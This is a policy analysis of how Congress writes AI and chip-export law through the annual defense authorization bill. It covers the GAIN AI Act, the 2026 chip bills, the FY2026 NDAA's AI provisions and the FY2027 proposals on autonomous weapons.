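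Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing four unnamed sources, reported on November 19 that Sacks had been leading a White House effort to get negotiators to drop the provision, and that the White House legislative affairs office had joined him. Axios put the provision's chances at "slim to none." Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* noted that Nvidia also opposed it. By December 3 lawmakers had kept the provision out of the final bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described as a massive lobbying win for the company.

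Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had passed, without a separate vote on removing it. The president did not have to veto anything or defend the decision in public. Supporters of the act have good reason to complain about that. An opponent could answer that senators had never voted on it separately either, so the negotiators only undid a choice that the Senate had made as part of a package. Both sides can complain that no member ever had to take a position on the act alone.

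The White House, with Sacks's support, asked the same negotiators in the same weeks to remove this provision and add preemption, but got only the removal. Two cases are not many, but the result fits the way the negotiation works. Adding a rider normally requires the consent of several leaders, while one determined objector may be enough to keep it out.

### The three chip bills of 2026

The effort to limit chip sales continued after the removal of the GAIN AI Act. On December 19, 2025, the day after Trump signed the FY2026 NDAA, Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act as a standalone bill. Mast chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. The administration was then moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Mast's bill would require the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of chips at least as capable as the H20, according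 to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

The committee approved the bill a month later with support from both parties. Its version also banned sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). By July the committee had approved versions of two more bills. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced AI chips abroad to catch smuggling. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

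That month all three bills were due to go into the Senate's manager's package for the FY2027 defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office published. Banks, the three bills' leading Republican supporter in the Senate, was working with Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee. The item also reported significant opposition to all three from the technology industry. But Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, so the Senate did not reach the package.

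The three bills therefore moved into the final negotiation, where Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had to agree because his committee handles export controls in the Senate. Scott agreed on December 3, 2026, shortly before opening a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the bills. Politico was more cautious, reporting that Scott had "for the first time signaled" support and calling this a significant endorsement, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

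The terms had changed along the way, according to Faisal:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell sales now lasts at least 18 months instead of two years. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act lets companies monitor their inventory as an alternative to tracking each chip's location.
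- The MATCH Act gives allies 150 days to align their rules with those of the United States. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML could do it with US permission.

Some of these changes matter a great deal to the companies involved. The difference between a ban and a permit could be worth a lot to ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The House committee's approval shows that members had studied the general idea of each bill, but not that they would have accepted these particular compromises, which a small group made later.

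Even so, the chip bills have had far more open discussion than the 2025 preemption proposal. A House committee voted on them, journalists reported their main terms for months, and supporters and opponents had time to lobby. Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that at the December 3 Senate hearing, which dealt with the problem the bills address, Huang told Scott that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules. At the same hearing, Banks brought up the GAIN AI Act, which had been removed from the defense bill in private a year earlier, and told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

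The package also limits the president's choices. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. That overstates the limit, since Trump vetoed the FY2021 bill, though Congress overrode him. In 2025, the White House had an easier option than a veto because it could persuade the negotiators before the text came out.

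As of December 4, 2026, the negotiators had not released the final FY2027 text, although Bloomberg expected it within days. Neither chamber had voted on it, so the three chip bills were agreed additions but not yet law. On the day of Scott's endorsement, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

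## The objection that AI is treated as a national security matter

Critics also object to the content of the AI laws that the defense bill produces. The objection combines three claims:

- The armed services committees favor military subjects, so the AI law they write is mostly about the military.
- Rivalry with China leads those committees to favor faster adoption of AI.
- The bill leaves out harms to civilians and duties on the private companies that develop AI.

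The FY2026 NDAA is a good test because so much of it concerns AI. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), written for government contractors, reports nearly three times as many AI measures as the FY2025 act had.

### How critics and defenders read the FY2026 act

*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) criticized the act in detail just before it passed. But Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns on civil liberties, approved of parts of it. He was glad that Congress had begun to regulate how intelligence agencies use AI to find possible targets for strikes and to search social media for threats.

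But he thought the rules lacked substance. Section 6602 directs intelligence agencies to track qualities such as the safety, fairness and lawfulness of their AI. President Biden's 2024 guidance was more specific. It named risks such as unlawful discrimination and remedies such as independent reviews, although it let agencies waive the remedies. Section 6602 also calls for model contract terms that would make agencies less dependent on their suppliers, but does not require agencies to use them.

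Toh's harshest criticism was of the general purchasing rules for military contracts. On some contracts, companies must certify their cost data so that the Pentagon can tell whether it is overpaying. The act raised the threshold for this requirement from $2 million to $10 million and exempted "nontraditional" contractors, which include many technology firms. In Toh's view, Congress was trying to reduce the risks of AI while pushing agencies to depend more on the companies that sell it. His colleague Ayoub (2026) warned in *The Business of Military AI* that, without more oversight, the Pentagon's rapid spending on new technology could endanger civil liberties and lives.

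These critics may still want Congress to use the defense bill. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposed that the FY2027 NDAA include "robust guardrails" to make the Pentagon protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reads the FY2026 act more favorably, arguing that it combines provisions promoting AI with many on safety and reduces dependence on China. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, and not only the states, must act now because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

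### What the FY2026 provisions do

The number of AI provisions in the act depends on the counting rule. ETO, a project at Georgetown University that runs the AGORA database of AI laws, counts 37 AI-related sections. The table uses a narrower rule. It includes sections whose titles name AI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, if they appear in GovWin's list or in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It leaves out sections on China's role in biotechnology. It also includes section 1061, on autonomous weapons, and the COINS Act, on investment abroad, because both matter to AI policy even though their titles don't name AI. Each item counts once, under its main effect.

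| Main effect | Provisions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed research or adoption | 224 (research institutes), 245 (biological data), 347 (logistics), 547 (training), 1007 (audits), 1534 (isolated environments for trying out AI) | 6 |
| Govern or secure the use of AI | 1061 (weapons waivers), 1512 (cybersecurity policy), 1513 (security rules for contractors), 1515 (cybersecurity training), 1533 (model assessment), 1535 (steering committee), 6601 (protection from theft and sabotage), 6602 and 6603 (intelligence agencies) | 9 |
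| Exclude Chinese technology or restrict investment in it | 1532 and 6604 (DeepSeek), COINS Act | 3 |

The largest group of provisions governs or secures AI, which supports Kraus's reading. But three other sections promote AI without naming it in their titles, through vehicle maintenance, joint research with Israel and other partners, and data work at embassies. Counting them would make the two largest groups equal. Four of the nine governing provisions (1512, 1513, 1515 and 6601) are also mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, which a committee worried about China would want anyway. The other five deal more directly with whether the systems work and how officials use them.

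The claim about faster adoption is therefore partly right. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology* describes the act as "focused on rapidly deploying" new technologies. Even members who want limits on military AI use similar language. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office of a bill to prohibit certain military uses of AI, opens by calling on the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale."

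The claim about military subjects is almost entirely true of this act. Apart from the COINS Act, everything in the table concerns defense or intelligence agencies. The act also included that year's State Department and intelligence authorizations, which extended its AI provisions beyond the Pentagon but not far beyond national security. Yet the National AI Initiative Act, which funds civilian research, shows that the defense bill can include other subjects when a civilian committee wants it to. A defense bill can also reasonably be mostly about defense, though this focus becomes a problem if Congress passes little other AI law.

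### Section 1535: planning for advanced AI

Section 1535 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials are to prepare the department for AI more advanced than any that existed when the law passed. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the deputy defense secretary and the second-ranking member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and the department's chief AI officer.

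The committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for evaluating and adopting advanced systems, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI). It must also propose a strategy with ethical and technical limits that keep "appropriate human decision making" to the extent practical, and consider how humans could override AI. The final law does not define AGI. According to Kraus, an earlier version defined it by the potential to match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks.

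The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which fought preemption in 2025, praised the committee as a way to watch and govern powerful AI before it arrives. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold were less sure in *The NDAA* (2026), a July assessment for the legal research group LawAI. They thought the committee could force the Pentagon to plan for threats it might otherwise neglect. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members could leave the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the harder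 disagreements.

### Section 1533: assessing the models in use

Section 1533 requires a team led by the chief AI officer to write a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the framework must cover performance standards, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The framework's stated purpose is also to enable the "rapid development or procurement" of models, so the section is not purely a safety measure.

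The team was due to be formed by June 1, 2026, and has until June 1, 2027, to finish the framework. The Pentagon must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028, more than two years after the law passed. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, so the framework could be out of date by the time it is finished.

A system counts as major only if it meets three conditions:

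- it is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose failure or compromise could do serious harm;
- at least 500 people in the department use it each year;
- it supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's administrative work.

The law also excludes systems used only for research or testing. The user threshold is the most questionable condition because the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A targeting tool with 100 users could do more harm than a scheduling tool with 50,000. The Pentagon could choose to assess the targeting tool, but the law would not require it to.

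### Section 1061: waivers for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Under this standard, a commander may judge the situation and deploy a weapon that then selects and attacks targets without a person approving each shot. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

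Congress has gradually demanded more information about the directive. The FY2024 NDAA required the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing it. The FY2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the FY2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver that gives the reason, describes the weapon and states the expected duration. The section also adds legal reviews to the annual reports.

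The duty is narrow but clear, and it covers any directive that replaces the present one. Toh noted that it does not limit the Pentagon's power to grant waivers. Basumallik and colleagues found another gap, since the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

### Provisions that bind private parties

Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or by companies linked to its funder, High Flyer. The ban also applies to contractors working on Pentagon contracts, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*. The secretary can waive it for research, security testing, military operations or "mission critical functions." The section only requires the secretary to "consider" guidance against other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though the Congressional Research Service's summary describes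 the ban as covering AI from those countries generally. Section 6604 bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

The COINS Act (Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act) reaches much further into the private sector. It lets the Treasury forbid Americans from investing in certain AI, chip and computing ventures linked to China and other "countries of concern," and requires them to report some others. Violators can face civil penalties or have to sell what they bought. The Treasury already had similar rules under a 2023 executive order, but the act gives them a firmer legal basis. It also authorizes $150 million a year for two years, about nine times the annual amount the Treasury requested for such a program in early 2024.

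So the defense bill can impose serious duties on private parties, contrary to the broadest version of the third claim. But the COINS Act also shows how much the national security framing matters. It covers American investment that might help a rival. It does not create new duties for a company that develops a model in the United States and sells it to the American public to test the model or compensate people it harms. The security rules for contractors in section 1513 come closer to regulating developers, but their purpose is to protect the Pentagon.

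### Whether the governing provisions bind

Most of the governing provisions require officials to write a policy but let them decide what it should contain. Section 1533 requires "governance structures" and assessment levels based on "ultimate use case-based risk" without defining either phrase. Basumallik and colleagues accept that detailed standards could become obsolete, but they think Congress should at least have listed what the Pentagon must consider.

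On January 9, 2026, three weeks after the NDAA became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not fully do what people intend. The strategy also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with obstacles to AI. Kraus, despite his favorable view of the act, concluded that the Pentagon might carry out section 1533 with less concern for safety than the text suggests.

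Section 1513 will test this. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI and apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules or similar action, so the standards could have real force. But officials must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI, and Hegseth's strategy suggests they would favor speed. Congress and the Pentagon agree more on cybersecurity than on other safety questions, so this provision is more likely than most to have an effect.

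The first deadlines fell between April and August 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues wrote, no public materials showed whether the steering committee existed or had met, three months after the deadline for creating it. That does not prove the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee. Other deadlines followed:

- June 1 for the model assessment team;
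- June 16 for an update to Congress on security rules for contractors;
- August 1 for a briefing on the environments for trying out AI;
- August 31 for a report on threats to the Pentagon's AI and its cybersecurity measures, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

Members of the defense committees can follow this work more easily than the public because they receive the briefings and the June update. But each briefing under section 1533 is due 30 days after the Pentagon completes a step, so if the Pentagon never completes the step, no briefing is due and members have to ask for one. Senator Jim Banks did so in March, requesting a staff briefing on the steering committee within 60 days.

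On June 5, President Trump issued a national security memorandum that gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to review their purchasing rules and bring in advanced models quickly. That deadline came about eight months before the one for the section 1533 framework, so the Pentagon could change how it buys AI before it decides how to assess it.

### The Anthropic dispute and the FY2027 bills

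A contract dispute made these questions more urgent. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI instead. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, called the designation an unprecedented coercive action against a prominent American technology firm.

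A company's contract terms protect the public only while the Pentagon needs that company. A statute would apply no matter which supplier the Pentagon chose, and "any lawful use" would no longer include what Congress had forbidden. It would also leave the decision to elected officials, which should appeal to people who dislike both the Pentagon's conduct and the idea of a company setting military policy.

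The Senate Armed Services Committee put such limits in its FY2027 bill in June. Their text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The House bill also covers autonomous weapons but gives the Pentagon more discretion.

| Subject | Senate committee's text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Writes standards and a review process into law | Tells the Pentagon to update its policy within a year |
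| Human role | Commanders and operators must be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force | The policy must preserve human command responsibility and identify who authorizes, supervises and ends the use of force |
| Testing | Requires tests in realistic operational conditions | Requires the policy to address testing |
| Failures | Central record of incidents | Program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

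The Senate text would also prohibit using AI for nuclear launch decisions, for certain domestic surveillance, and for lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The last two prohibitions largely overlap with Anthropic's terms. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the text drops a waiver that Slotkin's bill would have allowed for autonomous weapons. It is unclear, though, whether the existing waiver process in Directive 3000.09 would survive.

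ARI welcomed the Senate text and faulted the House draft for not strengthening human control. But Liang found the Senate text's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills, and the text does not ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon office that would check whether systems work as expected also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Its tests could matter a great deal, because in early testing Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent.

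The same Senate bill also promotes AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee says the bill includes a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed." A senator can consistently want this system and also want tests and human review, but those checks take time that a commander may not want to spend.

The proposals are weakest on harm to civilians in war. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills that preceded the committee's text systematically required an assessment of an AI system's risk to civilians before the military used it. Nor did they address reviews after strikes in which AI had contributed to civilian harm. They focused more on the final decision to use force than on AI that helps find and nominate targets. That earlier stage matters when targets come quickly, because a person can approve every target and still have little time to question any of them. In a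 sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with contributing to Maven workflows during the Iran war, when the military used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

### The reply that Congress can correct the law every year

Defenders can answer that a weak provision in one NDAA is often only a first step. Their best example is autonomous weapons, where three acts in a row only required information and the Senate committee now wants to put standards into law. The FY2025 act also put the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law, and a year later section 6601 gave the center the job of writing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage.

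The NDAA comes back every year, which few other bills do, and this is an advantage of using it for AI law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could use the annual cycle to write stricter rules that expire after one or two years, which would force members to revisit them. More regular briefings would also help members learn what to fix.

However, correction can be slow. Congress will have to write the FY2028 bill before it sees the results of the section 1533 assessments, unless the Pentagon finishes early. Members can also use each new bill to loosen rules, as they did with the cost data that Toh wanted contractors to provide. The armed services committees are most likely to return to problems they already follow. They have spent years asking about autonomous weapons, but they have less reason to notice that an AI product has harmed consumers. They would also normally need another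 committee's agreement to add a remedy.
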